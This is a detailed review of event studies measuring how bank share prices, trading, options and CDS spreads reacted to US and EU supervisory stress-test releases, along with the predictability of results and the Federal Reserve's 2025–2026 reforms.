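Another way to remove a shock common to all banks is to compare each bank with an index of bank shares. Sahin and colleagues did this to check their estimates. After the 2015 DFAST release, the 28 banks in their sample gained an average of 1.6 percent relative to the S&P 500, and 86 percent of them rose. Relative to the bank index, 14 rose and 14 fell, with a mean change of about 0.05 percent and a mean absolute change of about 1.6 percent.

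The reactions do cancel out, but only after the sector's common movement is removed. It is hard to tell whether 1.6 percent is unusual, because Sahin and colleagues do not report the same figure for ordinary days. Regional lenders such as Comerica, KeyCorp and Regions did best, while HSBC, Santander, State Street and Goldman Sachs did worst. The stress test could have caused this split, but so could a change in the outlook for interest rates.

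### What the untested banks' shares did

The supervisor published nothing about untested banks, so they serve as a comparison group. Their mean CAR over the nine dates was 0.76 percent, not significantly different from the tested banks' 0.87 percent. Average returns alone therefore show no effect of being tested.

The two groups did differ in absolute returns. The untested banks' mean absolute CAR was 2.38 percent, significantly lower than the tested banks' by 0.37 points. The gap is larger relative to each group's usual movement, because the untested banks' shares normally moved more. On release dates, the untested banks' shares moved 0.58 points more than usual, and the tested banks' moved 1.23 points more. Without 2009, the figures are 0.20 and 0.73. An industry-wide shock would produce that difference only if it hit tested banks harder, so the comparison is better evidence of news about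 the tested banks than their mean absolute CAR of 2.75 percent alone.

Flannery and colleagues also compared the tested banks with the largest companies outside banking and with other financial companies. The tested banks' shares moved and traded more on almost every date, so size alone does not explain the result.

The untested banks still reacted significantly on four of the nine dates. Investors may have learned from the results about loans and businesses that all banks share, or about how strict the Federal Reserve would be with banks it might test later. Flannery and colleagues used a regression to try to separate these explanations. If the news was about business conditions, the reaction should be larger at untested banks whose shares usually move with those of the tested banks. If it was about regulation, the reaction should be larger at untested banks with more than $30 billion of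 assets, which were closer to the size threshold for testing. They found a strong effect of similarity in share movements and no significant effect of size, and concluded that at least part of the news concerned the industry's condition.

That conclusion is weaker than the regression results suggest. A bank whose shares closely follow other banks' shares will also respond more to unrelated banking news. The estimated effect is also implausibly large for most years. One standard deviation of extra similarity adds about 2 percentage points to the absolute CAR, which is more than the untested banks' average movement outside 2009, so the 2009 crisis release must account for much of the effect.

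The regressions on risk have a similar problem. Flannery and colleagues find that shares in tested banks with heavier losses in 2007 and 2008 moved more on release dates, by about 0.6 points for each standard deviation of losses. Shares in banks with less equity relative to their assets also moved more. Flannery and colleagues infer that stress tests reveal more about risky banks. But risky banks' shares move more on any day, and the regressions measure the reaction as total absolute CAR, without subtracting each bank's normal level.

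The result for trading volume does not have this flaw, because extra trading should average zero for every bank in ordinary times. Extra trading also rises with crisis losses, by about 0.75 percent of a bank's shares for each standard deviation of losses, and this is the main evidence for the claim about risky banks.

### Trading, options and credit default swaps

Trading volume is also useful because a result that makes some investors more optimistic and others less so may lead them to trade heavily with each other while the price hardly changes. Flannery and colleagues found extra trading in the tested banks' shares on all nine dates. Over three days it averaged 1.62 percent of the banks' shares, or 0.71 percent without 2009. The effect was significant on seven dates, though on one of them only at the 10 percent level. For untested banks, the average was 0.13 percent, which is not significant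 when the 2009 baseline is the calmer period after the release.

Heavy trading does not always mean that investors learned something about a bank's loans. CCAR decisions changed dividends and share buybacks, which can make some funds buy or sell, and in 2009 banks were about to sell large amounts of new shares. Even so, trading volume separates tested from untested banks more clearly than returns do.

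The evidence from option prices is more mixed. An option's price implies how much investors expect the share to fluctuate, and this implied volatility usually falls after a company reports earnings, because the report settles some uncertainty. After stress-test releases, it fell significantly on three of the nine dates and rose significantly on two. Flannery and colleagues suggest that a release can add uncertainty when it raises doubts about how the Federal Reserve will treat a bank, for instance after the Fed objects to a capital plan on qualitative grounds.

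But they did not adjust implied volatility for market-wide changes, as they did for returns and volume. Implied volatility at the tested banks fell most around the 2011 release, by 21 percent, when the Federal Reserve had published no results for individual banks. It also fell by 18 percent at the untested banks, and the difference is not significant. A general fall in market anxiety is a more likely cause than the stress test.

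Creditors seem to have learned little from the stress tests after 2009. Excluding that year, the tested banks' CDS spreads moved by 3.12 percent around releases, compared with 3.10 percent in ordinary times. Only the 2009 reaction was significant at the 5 percent level. Flannery and colleagues suggest that creditors thought the severe scenarios were too unlikely to change their view of default. Sahin and colleagues found that CDS spreads fell by an average of 5 basis points around the 2013 CCAR results, but the fall was significant only at the 10 percent level.

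### Why other studies found weaker reactions

Sahin and colleagues studied the same nine releases and concluded that results after 2009 only occasionally moved share prices. Their mean CARs have the same sign as those of Flannery and colleagues on seven of the nine dates, and the two exceptions are small. But none of Sahin and colleagues' mean CARs is significant at the 5 percent level.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of days. Sahin and colleagues centre their three-day window on the release date instead of the next trading day. Because the Federal Reserve usually publishes after the market closes, two of the three days come before the news. For May 2009 they also report returns over longer and shorter windows. Subtracting one window's return from another's gives the average abnormal return of the 18 tested banks on each day.

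| 2009 | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| 6 May | +7.7% |
| 7 May (results after the close) | −1.2% |
| 8 May | +7.8% |
| 11 May | −4.9% |
| 12 May | −3.7% |

The banks gained 14.3 percent from 6 to 8 May, the headline figure reported by Sahin and colleagues. More than half of that gain came the day before the release. On 7, 8 and 11 May, the days Flannery and colleagues used, the banks gained 1.7 percent, close to that study's estimate of 2.4 percent. The difference between 14.3 and 2.4 percent therefore comes mostly from the choice of days, not the models. Peristiani and colleagues also measured 6 to 8 May, so some of their 7.9 percent may have come before the release too.

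Bank shares may have risen on 6 May because investors had early word of the results, or for another reason. They lost their 8 May gain by the end of 12 May. Shareholders may have been reacting to banks selling new shares, but the daily figures are too noisy to confirm this.

A wrong date may explain the disagreement over DFAST 2014, the release that best fits the argument that reactions cancel out on average. The Federal Reserve published those results on 20 March, but a chronology in the working paper by Sahin and colleagues gives 18 March. If they used that date in their calculations, their window closed the day before the results came out. The journal article reports the same average return as the working paper, so any mistake would have carried over.

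The remaining disagreement is about statistical significance. For the 2015 CCAR results, Sahin and colleagues estimate 1.4 percent, significant at the 10 percent level, while Flannery and colleagues estimate 1.6 percent, significant at the 1 percent level. Sahin and colleagues correct for bank shares moving together, whereas Flannery and colleagues use a standard t-test for the mean CAR. The more cautious test is better here, for the same reasons as with the 2009 averages. But the objection that reactions cancel out on average still stands, because Sahin and colleagues never test the average absolute return.

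Separating banks that passed from banks that fell short of capital or had problems with their capital plans prevents some of the cancelling. After the 2012 results, banks that passed gained 2.9 percent and the others lost 0.8 percent. After the 2015 CCAR results, banks that passed gained 1.6 percent and the others lost 0.6 percent. Only three listed banks failed in 2012 and two in 2015, so these comparisons depend on very few shares.

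Whether a bank passed or failed is also a poor measure of how much its result surprised investors. Citigroup's shares fell 4.6 percent after the 2014 CCAR results, in which the Federal Reserve objected to its capital plan. Morgan Stanley and Fifth Third passed, but their shares still fell 4.3 percent and 3.2 percent. Zions failed and its shares fell only 1.1 percent, perhaps because the DFAST results had already shown its weak projected capital six days earlier.

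In the working paper, Sahin and colleagues found "little evidence" that stress tests affected share prices in most years. The journal version has the same table of average returns, but its abstract says that stress tests moved stock and credit markets after the results came out. The table supports the working paper's conclusion better.

*March Madness in Wall Street* (Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro, 2015) concludes that the tests contain important new information, especially in times of financial distress. According to Flannery and colleagues, however, the paper finds no significant effect on absolute CARs, and finds unusual trading only after the 2009 and 2012 releases. It uses a longer event window, which makes a brief reaction harder to detect. With the earlier figures, news worth 1.56 percent raises the average three-day movement from 1.31 to 2.04 percent, an increase of 56 percent. Over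 eleven days, the ordinary movement would be about 2.5 percent, and the same news would raise it to about 3.0 percent, an increase of only 18 percent.

Andrew Bird and coauthors used daily data instead in a 2015 paper. Flannery and colleagues report that it found larger absolute abnormal returns, on average, on the CCAR dates of 2012 to 2014, and more trading than on the days just before. The finding on returns fits the view that reactions are brief. The finding on trading is harder to interpret, because investors who know that stress-test results are coming may wait to trade until they see them.

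The fall in banks' sensitivity to the market, or beta, that Sahin and colleagues found after the 2009 results recurred in some later years. Beta fell by 0.22 after the 2013 results and 0.26 after the 2015 results, with no significant change in 2012 or 2014. To find out why, they used the fact that:

beta = correlation with the market × (bank's volatility / market's volatility)

Sahin and colleagues treat a fall in the correlation as a fall in risk across the banking system. The correlation fell significantly in 2012 but not in 2013 or 2015, so the lower betas in those two years came mostly from bank shares becoming less volatile relative to the market. They conclude that stress tests helped to reduce risk. But these estimates, like the 2009 one, also cover months after each release, and the study has no untested banks for comparison.

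### Whether official results displaced analysts

Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra warned in 2014 that publishing stress tests might reduce the amount of information in the market if it discourages private research. Investors who trust the supervisor's figures may pay less for analysts' work, even when the analysts know something the supervisor does not. Share prices would then contain less independent information.

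Flannery and colleagues tested this with analysts' quarterly earnings forecasts from mid-2006 to early 2015. They compared changes at the tested banks with changes at other large banks, allowing for size, recent returns and whether a bank was about to report a loss. The other banks gained two or three analysts each, and the banks tested since 2009 gained about four more than that. Banks that joined the tests in 2014 gained about one more analyst than the other banks, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level.

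This is good evidence that analysts did not leave in large numbers, but it does not show that stress tests attracted analysts. The banks tested from 2009 were the largest in the country, and investors had many other reasons to follow them closely because of the crisis.

The evidence on forecast quality is less informative. Neither the errors in analysts' forecasts nor the disagreement among analysts changed significantly. But the regressions explain only 1 to 7 percent of the variation in forecast errors, so they could easily miss a modest decline in accuracy.

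Fernandes and colleagues reach a similar view in *March madness in Wall Street*. In one version of the abstract they write that disclosure seems to help reduce the information gap between insiders and outsiders, but in another they write only that it appears not to make the gap worse.

### Whether reactions faded

Each release could become less surprising as more analysts follow the tests and experience with them grows. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala argued in 2015 that the results had become predictable and their effect on the market had declined. *Are Stress Tests Still Informative?* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, replied that reactions had shrunk since 2012 but stayed roughly equal from 2013 to 2015. The post shares two of its three authors with the absolute-return study.

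The excess absolute CAR, the total minus its ordinary level, gives some support to both sides. It was 6.7 points in 2009, using the later baseline, then 0.8 in 2011 and 2.5 in 2012. On the six dates from 2013 to 2015 it was 0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.7 points. These later reactions were clearly smaller than those in 2009 and 2012, but they did not keep shrinking. The Liberty Street Economics post reports that a statistical test cannot reject equal reactions from 2013 to 2015. With only six dates, the test would have trouble detecting a gradual decline.

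The data in all of these studies end in 2015. Sahin and colleagues published in 2020 but kept to the same years to make their results comparable with earlier work. The years after the crisis were also fairly good for large banks, and Flannery and colleagues warn that results might differ in harsher conditions.

The tests have changed since then. In 2017 the Federal Reserve stopped objecting on qualitative grounds to the capital plans of large but less complex banks, which removed one source of surprise for their shareholders. The reactions of 2013 to 2015 are therefore an uncertain guide to a release like the one in June 2026, when every bank stayed well above the minimum.

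## Whether the US results could be predicted in advance

An investor forecasting a bank's March 2014 stress-test result could have started from its result a year earlier. The bank still held mostly the same kinds of loans, the Federal Reserve used similar models, and the scenario was again a deep recession. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, measured how accurate such a forecast would have been by comparing projected losses for each loan type from one year to the next at the 18 banks that took part in the tests of 2012, 2013 and 2014.

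The correlation between the 2012 and 2013 projected losses was 0.96, and between the 2013 and 2014 losses it was 0.97, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the largest banks don't dominate. Projected trading losses, which only six of the banks had in all three years, had correlations of about 0.95 and 0.93, even though trading portfolios change much faster than loan books. These correlations are the main evidence for their argument that the results had become predictable.

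### What a correlation of 0.97 leaves unexplained

If this year's figures have a correlation of r with last year's, the best straight-line forecast has a typical error of:

typical error = √(1 − r²) × standard deviation of this year's figures

At r = 0.97, √(1 − r²) is 0.243, so the errors are still about a quarter as large as the differences between the figures. If the base-10 logarithms of the losses have a standard deviation of 0.6, which is roughly what the published means and medians imply, the typical error is 0.243 × 0.6, or about 0.146. Since 10^0.146 is 1.4, a typical loss would be 40 percent above the forecast or 29 percent below it.

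The correlation is also high partly because banks differ so much in size. A projected loss is the amount of loans multiplied by the loss rate, and everybody knows that Bank of America has more loans than Comerica. In this invented example, the loss rates in the first year give no help at all in predicting those in the second:

| Bank | Loans, $ billion | Loss rate, year 1 | Loss rate, year 2 | Loss, year 1 | Loss, year 2 |
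|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 50 | 50 |
| B | 200 | 5% | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 10 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two years' loss rates is zero, while the correlation between the dollar losses is 0.97 and between their logarithms 0.95. Shareholders would certainly have noticed that bank B's projected loss doubled and bank C's halved.

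Glasserman and Tangirala also report correlations for loss rates, which better indicate what investors could not foresee. The table lists some of their figures and adds the unexplained share, √(1 − r²).

| | r, 2012–13 | Unexplained | r, 2013–14 | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, log scale | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Loss rates, all loan types together | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
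| The same without one outlier | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| First-lien mortgages | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Junior-lien mortgages | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Commercial real estate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The outlier is Goldman Sachs, whose business loans had a projected loss rate of 49.8 percent in 2013. Dropping it is reasonable because the projected loss on those loans was only $1.4 billion, compared with the bank's $24.9 billion of projected trading and counterparty losses.

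But combining all loan types also raises the correlation, just as combining large and small banks does, because credit cards lose more than mortgages in any recession. In 2014, the average projected loss rates were 15.6 percent for credit cards and 4.6 percent for mortgages. Within a single loan type, predictability that year ranged from almost complete for credit cards to poor for junior-lien mortgages. For first-lien mortgages, the loss rates had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across banks, so the typical forecasting error was about 1.4 points, or $1.4 billion on $100 billion of mortgages.

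Errors in different loan types partly offset each other, and Glasserman and Tangirala find that a bank's overall loan loss rate was steadier than the rates for its separate loan types. But a bank's capital also depends on its revenue and trading results. Projected pre-tax income as a percentage of assets had a correlation of only 0.72 between 2013 and 2014, mostly because of Ally.

Every correlation for loss rates was higher for 2013–14 than for 2012–13, which is the evidence that predictability was increasing. But with only two pairs of years, the increase could easily be chance.

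### How little the scenario mattered

In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results for two scenarios, one severe and one milder. Each set the paths of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt quite different banks and loans. Glasserman and Tangirala found instead that one set of results was nearly a scaled-up copy of the other. For Bank of America, the relation across loan types, in percent, was:

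loss rate in severe scenario = 0.65 + 1.25 × loss rate in milder scenario

The average R² of such equations across 30 banks was 0.96. Some of that fit again comes from credit cards losing more than mortgages, but the relation also holds across banks within each loan type, with an R² of at least 0.90. Glasserman and Tangirala call the pattern puzzling and suspect that it reflects the testing process more than how banks would actually lose money.

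For first-lien mortgages, the R² was 0.90 between the two recession scenarios applied to the same loans in the same year, but only 0.49 (0.70 squared) between the 2013 and 2014 tests. The groups of banks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the forecasting error came from changes in the banks' loans and the Federal Reserve's models, and relatively little from the details of the scenario.

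Investors could foresee much of the scenario. Flannery (2019) points out in *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* that when unemployment is low, the Federal Reserve's rules require the scenario to raise it to at least 10 percent. Afanasyeva, Bassett and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Empirical Regularities in Variable Comovement in Stress Test Scenarios* that the average unemployment path in the severe scenarios of 2014 to 2025 closely followed the one from the 2007–2009 crisis.

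### A one-day test of share prices

Glasserman and Tangirala checked whether investors had learned anything from the loss rates published on 20 March 2014. They correlated banks' loss rates with their abnormal returns from the close that day to the close on 21 March. The correlation was +0.12, which was not significant.

To isolate the surprise, they also built a simple forecast. They fitted a line relating the 2013 loss rates to the 2012 ones, used it to predict the 2014 rates from the 2013 ones, and treated the error as the surprise:

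surprise = 2014 loss rate − (a + b × 2013 loss rate)

Higher losses than expected should lower a share price, so the correlation with abnormal returns should be negative. It was +0.29, again not significant.

This is weak evidence that the results contained no news. The test covers 17 banks, excluding Ally, which had no traded shares at the time. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation had been −0.3, the test would have detected it only about one time in five. The 95 percent confidence interval around +0.29 runs from about −0.22 to +0.68, so the data are consistent with a modest reaction in the expected direction. Because bank shares move together, the test is even weaker than these figures suggest.

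The measured surprise also contains a lot of error. Investors had a year of earnings reports and the published scenario, neither of which is in the forecast, and Glasserman and Tangirala acknowledge that the market probably had a better forecast. If investors already knew half of the variance in the measured surprise, a true correlation of −0.4 would appear as −0.4 × √0.5, or −0.28.

They also caution that the Federal Reserve announced its decisions on capital plans at the same time, including its objection to Citigroup's, which would make it very hard to isolate the effect of the loss rates. But Flannery and colleagues date those decisions to 26 March, six days after the stress-test results were published on 20 March. If that is right, the one-day return avoids this problem, though it still mixes reactions to loan losses with reactions to the revenue, trading losses and capital ratios published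 the same day.

The test also covers only one date. A different set of banks could have surprised investors in another year. In the year tested, other changes that day, such as a rise in the prospects of regional lenders, could have hidden a reaction to the loss rates.

### Why prices kept moving

Flannery and colleagues found that tested banks' shares moved more than usual around the same release. Anna Kovner, a coauthor, later extended their series by three years. Flannery (2019) reports that the absolute reactions were significant in every year's test through 2018, and concludes that the tests continued to give investors information relevant to share prices.

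The two findings are compatible. Glasserman and Tangirala tested whether prices moved in the direction that loan losses would suggest, while the absolute measure includes any reaction to the release, along with reactions to unrelated news about banks. Flannery reports that untested banks also reacted significantly to every DFAST release through 2018, which could again reflect news about the whole industry, from the test or from elsewhere.

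Loan losses alone probably do not explain the reactions, as a rough calculation shows. In 2014 the 18 banks had average projected loan losses of $17.4 billion, which at an average loss rate of 5.9 percent implies loans of about $300 billion each. Their overall loss rates had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. If the correlation with the previous year was 0.9, the typical error in predicting a bank's loss rate from the previous year's was 0.44 × 2.6, or 1.1 points, which is about $3.3 billion of projected losses. The effect of news on share prices, estimated earlier at 1.6 percent, is about $1 billion for a $60 billion bank. For loan losses alone to explain that effect, shareholders would have to lose roughly 30 cents for every extra dollar of loss in a recession that will probably not happen. That seems too much, even allowing for the cost of holding more capital, so other parts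 of the results or unrelated news must have contributed.

Banks became fairly good at predicting the results. Gutierrez Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane (2016), in *Stress testing convergence*, observed that some banks were keeping thinner cushions above the required capital as the process became more stable. Flannery reports that only six of 35 banks had to reduce their planned payouts after the 2018 stress test, and only two of 18 in 2019. The three banks that missed the common equity tier 1 capital requirement in 2018 fell short by 0.1 to 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. But a bank can also avoid failing by holding plenty of spare capital. Even if banks did forecast the results accurately, their shareholders may not have been able to, because a bank knows its own loans far better than investors do.

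### Forecasting from public data

Besides looking at last year's result, outsiders can use models that rely only on public data. Glasserman and Tangirala list several, including CLASS (Capital and Loss Assessment under Stress Scenarios), which Beverly Hirtle and colleagues developed at the New York Fed. They report that CLASS forecasts were significantly correlated with the Federal Reserve's results.

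A forecaster with such a model first estimates how banks' losses and revenue have responded to variables such as unemployment, then applies those relationships to the published scenario. In an invented model of credit card losses, the equation might be, in percent:

loss rate this quarter = 0.5 × loss rate last quarter + 0.05 × unemployment rate

With unemployment steady at 4 percent, the loss rate stays at 0.4 percent a quarter. If the scenario raises unemployment to 10 percent and keeps it there, the loss rate rises to 0.70 percent, then 0.85 percent, and gradually approaches 1 percent. Over nine quarters, a bank with $100 billion of card loans would lose $8.4 billion. If the Federal Reserve used a coefficient on unemployment of 0.04 instead of 0.05, the projected loss would be $6.8 billion. An outsider who knew the bank's loans and the scenario perfectly, but had the wrong coefficient,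 could therefore be off by $1.6 billion.

The Federal Reserve's revenue models have a similar structure, with 24 separate components that adjust gradually from their recent levels. Flannery notes that as of 2019 the Fed had published the general form of these equations but not the coefficients. It had also published estimated losses on sample portfolios of credit card and business loans, so outsiders could infer part of how the models worked.

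### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing far more about its stress tests. It would disclose its models every year, including their equations, variables and coefficients, and invite comments on the scenarios, according to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025). It released comprehensive model documentation and proposed scenarios for 2026 with the proposals, before any final rule, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

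The 6–1 vote that Campbell reported, on 30 September 2026, made the changes final. 鲍's Chinese news report on the vote, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, gives the details. Besides inviting comments each year, the Federal Reserve will run two sets of market shocks on banks with large trading books and use whichever produces the larger loss. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient.

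A second rule concerns the stress capital buffer, the extra capital that each bank must hold, which depends on how far its capital falls in the test. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will base the buffer on the average of a bank's last two results. It expects the changes to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, and simple arithmetic gives the same answer:

change in average = (this year's result − result two years ago) / 2

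If results vary independently around a steady level, the typical change over two years is as large as the change over one, so dividing a two-year change by two gives half the typical one-year change.

The rule responds to a complaint that seems to contradict the evidence of predictability. In 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke of "excessive volatility" in the results, as quoted in American Banker's *Banks cruise through Fed stress tests, earning capital break*. A year earlier Tarullo (2024), a former Federal Reserve governor, had called the test a "more routinized, predictable process". Both could be right, because the ranking of the banks can stay the same while their results change. If every bank's projected fall in capital goes from 2 points to 3 and back to 2, last year's ranking predicts this year's perfectly, even though every bank's requirement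 rises by a point and then falls by a point.

Averaging does not reduce what investors can learn about a bank's loans from a release. Suppose they expect the bank's capital to fall by 4 points in the test, as it did last year, but it falls by 3. If we ignore the minimum buffer of 2.5 percent, this surprise used to lower the capital requirement by 1 point for one year. With averaging, it lowers the requirement by half a point in each of two years.

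### What should happen to prices

If outsiders can compute a result in advance, its publication should move share prices less. How much less will depend on how much of the surprise came from the Federal Reserve's models. Investors cannot see the detailed loan data that banks send the Federal Reserve, so publishing the models' coefficients helps banks predict the results more than it helps investors.

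Suppose the standard deviation is 4 in some unit for uncertainty about the models and 3 for uncertainty about the loans. If the two are independent, the total is √(4² + 3²), or 5. Publishing the models in full would reduce it to 3. The same proportional reduction in the earlier estimates would cut the movement caused by news from 1.56 to 0.94 percent. The mean absolute CAR, which includes ordinary noise, would fall from 2.04 to 1.61 percent. With one release a year, a researcher might need many years to be confident of a change that small.

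A more sensitive test would use differences between banks. The researcher would run the published models on public data before each release and split every bank's result in two:

result = forecast from published models + remaining error

On release day, share prices should respond to the forecast error but not to the forecast itself. Some of the reaction missing from release day should appear earlier, on the day the Federal Reserve publishes its models, especially at banks whose projected losses are much higher or lower under the new models.

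The event studies discussed so far include no US release after 2018, so they cannot test this prediction. The June 2026 results would not test it cleanly either. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in February that it would keep capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. A weak reaction in June might therefore mean that investors had predicted the results, or that they had no immediate consequences for payouts. The 2027 release will be a more useful test because it should affect requirements again.

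Some evidence suggests that outsiders foresaw the general direction of the 2026 results. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts had expected better results from banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets that had skipped the 2025 test, because the scenario and assumptions looked easier than in 2024. Citizens Financial's projected fall in capital shrank from 4.0 points to 2.0, and KeyCorp's result also improved. But expecting better results is much less precise than forecasting a 2.0-point fall, and the report appeared on the day of the results, so it can't replace forecasts recorded beforehand.

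A test that outsiders can compute exactly may also stop measuring the risk it was designed for. Flannery (2019) gives the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored mortgage companies. A 1992 law required their regulator to publish its entire stress test, including the scenarios, equations and coefficients. The regulator first ran the test in 2002 and did not update its mortgage default models before the government took over both companies in 2008. According to Scott Frame and colleagues, cited by Flannery, regular updates would have revealed serious solvency problems nearly two years earlier. They blame the failure to update partly on the slow public notice and comment that each change required.

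## The European results of 2010 and 2011: telling the verdict from the data published with it

European supervisors gave investors much more raw data than the Federal Reserve did. In July 2011, the EBA published each bank's projected capital alongside a long list of the loans and bonds the bank already held. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as information producers*, put the total at some 3,400 figures per bank. If a bank's shares moved on the next trading day, investors may have been reacting to the verdict (the projected capital ratio and whether it cleared the minimum) or, equally, to the list.

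Whether investors used the past data or the simulated results affects what supervisors should publish. Bianchi argues in *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work* that if only the past data moved prices, supervisors would have no reason to release the simulated results and could discuss them privately with the banks.

### What came out each July

The verdicts took much the same form in both years, but the 2011 release included far more data. Ellahie (2012), in *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests*, counts 142 data points in the 2010 release and 3,200 in 2011.

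| | 23 July 2010 | 15 July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 91 | 90 |
| Minimum ratio | 6% (tier 1) | 5% (core tier 1, a narrower measure) |
| Banks below it | 7 | 8, or 20 before counting new capital and government support up to April |
| Document for each bank | 1 page | 11 pages and a spreadsheet |
| Government bonds | Holdings by country, which most banks published separately at the supervisors' request | Holdings by country, maturity and accounting treatment |
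| Other lending by country | No | Yes |

The extra detail was largely a response to critics who had called the 2010 test too lenient, according to *Mandatory supervisory disclosure, voluntary disclosure, and risk-taking of financial institutions* (Bischof and Daske, 2012). The detail let investors rerun the test with harsher assumptions.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €200 billion and projected capital of €14 billion, a ratio of 7 percent, so it passes comfortably. It also holds €20 billion of risky government bonds outside its trading book. The supervisors marked down government bonds only in trading books, so the test counted little or no loss on these bonds. An investor who expects them to lose a quarter of their value subtracts €5 billion from the bank's capital. That leaves a ratio of 4.5 percent, below the minimum, so the bank's shares could fall on the day it passes.

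Some bank analysts valued the data more than the verdict. Ellahie quotes analysts who wrote that the 2011 result was "of limited value to us" but praised the "excellent new input data" published with it.

### Which figures moved share prices

Petrella and Resti studied 96 EU banks, tested and untested, around the 2011 release. They weighed three hypotheses, which Bianchi describes. Under the "irrelevance" hypothesis, investors learn nothing from the release. Under the "zoom" hypothesis, they learn from the detailed past data, and under the "stress" hypothesis they learn from the simulation. The last two can both be true. In simplified form, the test is a regression across banks:

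CAR = c + d × past data + e × stress results + noise

If only the zoom hypothesis holds, e is zero. If only the stress hypothesis holds, d is zero.

Petrella and Resti found that investors responded to the past data but also attached considerable importance to measures of how vulnerable each bank was to the simulated downturn. Those measures include stand-ins for liquidity risk (the danger that a bank cannot renew its funding) and model risk (the danger that the models used to measure its risks are wrong), so the "stress" information covers more than the verdict. A bank's funding and its choice of risk models are facts about the bank today, and investors could use them without believing the projected capital ratio.

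Banks' holdings of government bonds were less clearly related to their returns than one might expect during a sovereign debt crisis. The relationship appeared when the holdings were considered alone, but it was no longer statistically significant once the regression included other variables. That can happen when banks that hold a lot of risky government debt also have weak funding. If investors sell banks because of their weak funding, the shares of banks with a lot of government debt will fall too, and only a regression that includes both variables can show which one investors cared about. Even that regression may not separate the two effects when the variables are closely related and the sample is small, so the result does not prove that investors ignored the bonds.

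The same difficulty affects the finding in favour of the stress results. Only about fifty of the tested banks had listed shares (Ellahie's matched sample has 53), which is too few for a regression across banks to include 3,400 variables. The stress results may therefore stand in for past data that the researchers left out.

Here is an invented case in which investors pay no attention to the simulation. S is a bank's holdings of government bonds and P its property loans, both as percentages of risk-weighted assets. The test projects a fall in the capital ratio, in percentage points, of:

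fall = 0.2 × S + 0.1 × P

Investors look only at the property loans in the published data, and sell the banks that have more of them:

CAR = −0.1 × P

Solving the first equation for P and putting it into the second gives:

CAR = −1 × fall + 0.2 × S

A researcher who includes the projected fall and the government bonds, but not the property loans, gets a perfect fit. Although nobody used the simulation, it appears to explain the returns, with shareholders losing 1 percent for each point of projected fall. Holding government bonds also appears to raise returns.

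Petrella and Resti may well have avoided an error this extreme, but any study of the 2011 release has to choose a handful of variables from thousands. A simulated result summarises many of the others, so it is likely to explain more than any one of them in a regression with few variables. The evidence against the irrelevance hypothesis is therefore stronger than the evidence that investors valued the simulation itself.

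Petrella and Resti also conclude that investors could not anticipate the results, which fits the view that banks were opaque before the release. In the US in 2009, by contrast, investors seem to have known which banks were weak but not how weak they were. The European banks came from 21 countries with different reporting habits, so they may have been harder to compare.

Failing to find anticipation is weaker evidence than finding it, though. With fifty banks, the correlation between earlier returns and later results must exceed about 0.28 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so investors could have foreseen part of the results without the data showing it. Alves, Mendes and Pereira da Silva also find that shareholders did not anticipate the 2010 and 2011 results, but that the CDS market partly did. They report some evidence of a reverse reaction in CDS after the release, which might mean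 that traders had overreacted beforehand.

### Bid-ask spreads and uncertainty

Share prices show whether investors changed their view of a bank's value. Bid-ask spreads measure opacity more directly. A dealer might buy a share at €9.98 and sell it at €10.02, a spread of 0.4 percent. A dealer who suspects that some customers know more about the bank expects to lose money to them on average, and widens the spread for everyone to make up for it. A release that gives all investors the same facts should narrow the spread.

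Ellahie distinguishes this information asymmetry, in which some investors know more than others, from uncertainty, in which even well-informed investors cannot tell what a bank is worth. A release can reduce one while increasing the other. If it shows that a bank holds a lot of Italian debt, investors who already knew this lose their advantage, but the bank may become harder to value because all investors now have to worry about whether Italy will repay.

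Ellahie measured asymmetry with the bid-ask spreads of shares, short-dated bonds and long-dated bonds, after removing the parts that reflect dealers' ordinary costs. He measured uncertainty with the volatility implied by option prices and the ratio of one-year to five-year CDS spreads. The ratio captures uncertainty because unreliable accounts raise the price of one-year protection the most: the bank may already be close to a default that reliable accounts would probably have revealed in advance.

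He then compared the tested banks with similar companies that supervisors had not tested:

effect = change at tested banks − change at comparison companies

Ellahie used three comparison groups: untested EU banks, a wider group that added banks from Australia, Canada and the US, and EU companies outside banking. To judge significance, Ellahie repeated the calculation around randomly chosen dates and checked how often an effect as large appeared by chance.

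Bid-ask spreads did not change significantly in the four days after either release. Over a month, there was still no effect in 2010. In 2011 spreads narrowed relative to all three groups, but the change was significant only for bonds. Compared with companies outside banking, spreads narrowed by 11 percent on short-dated bonds and 14 percent on long-dated ones.

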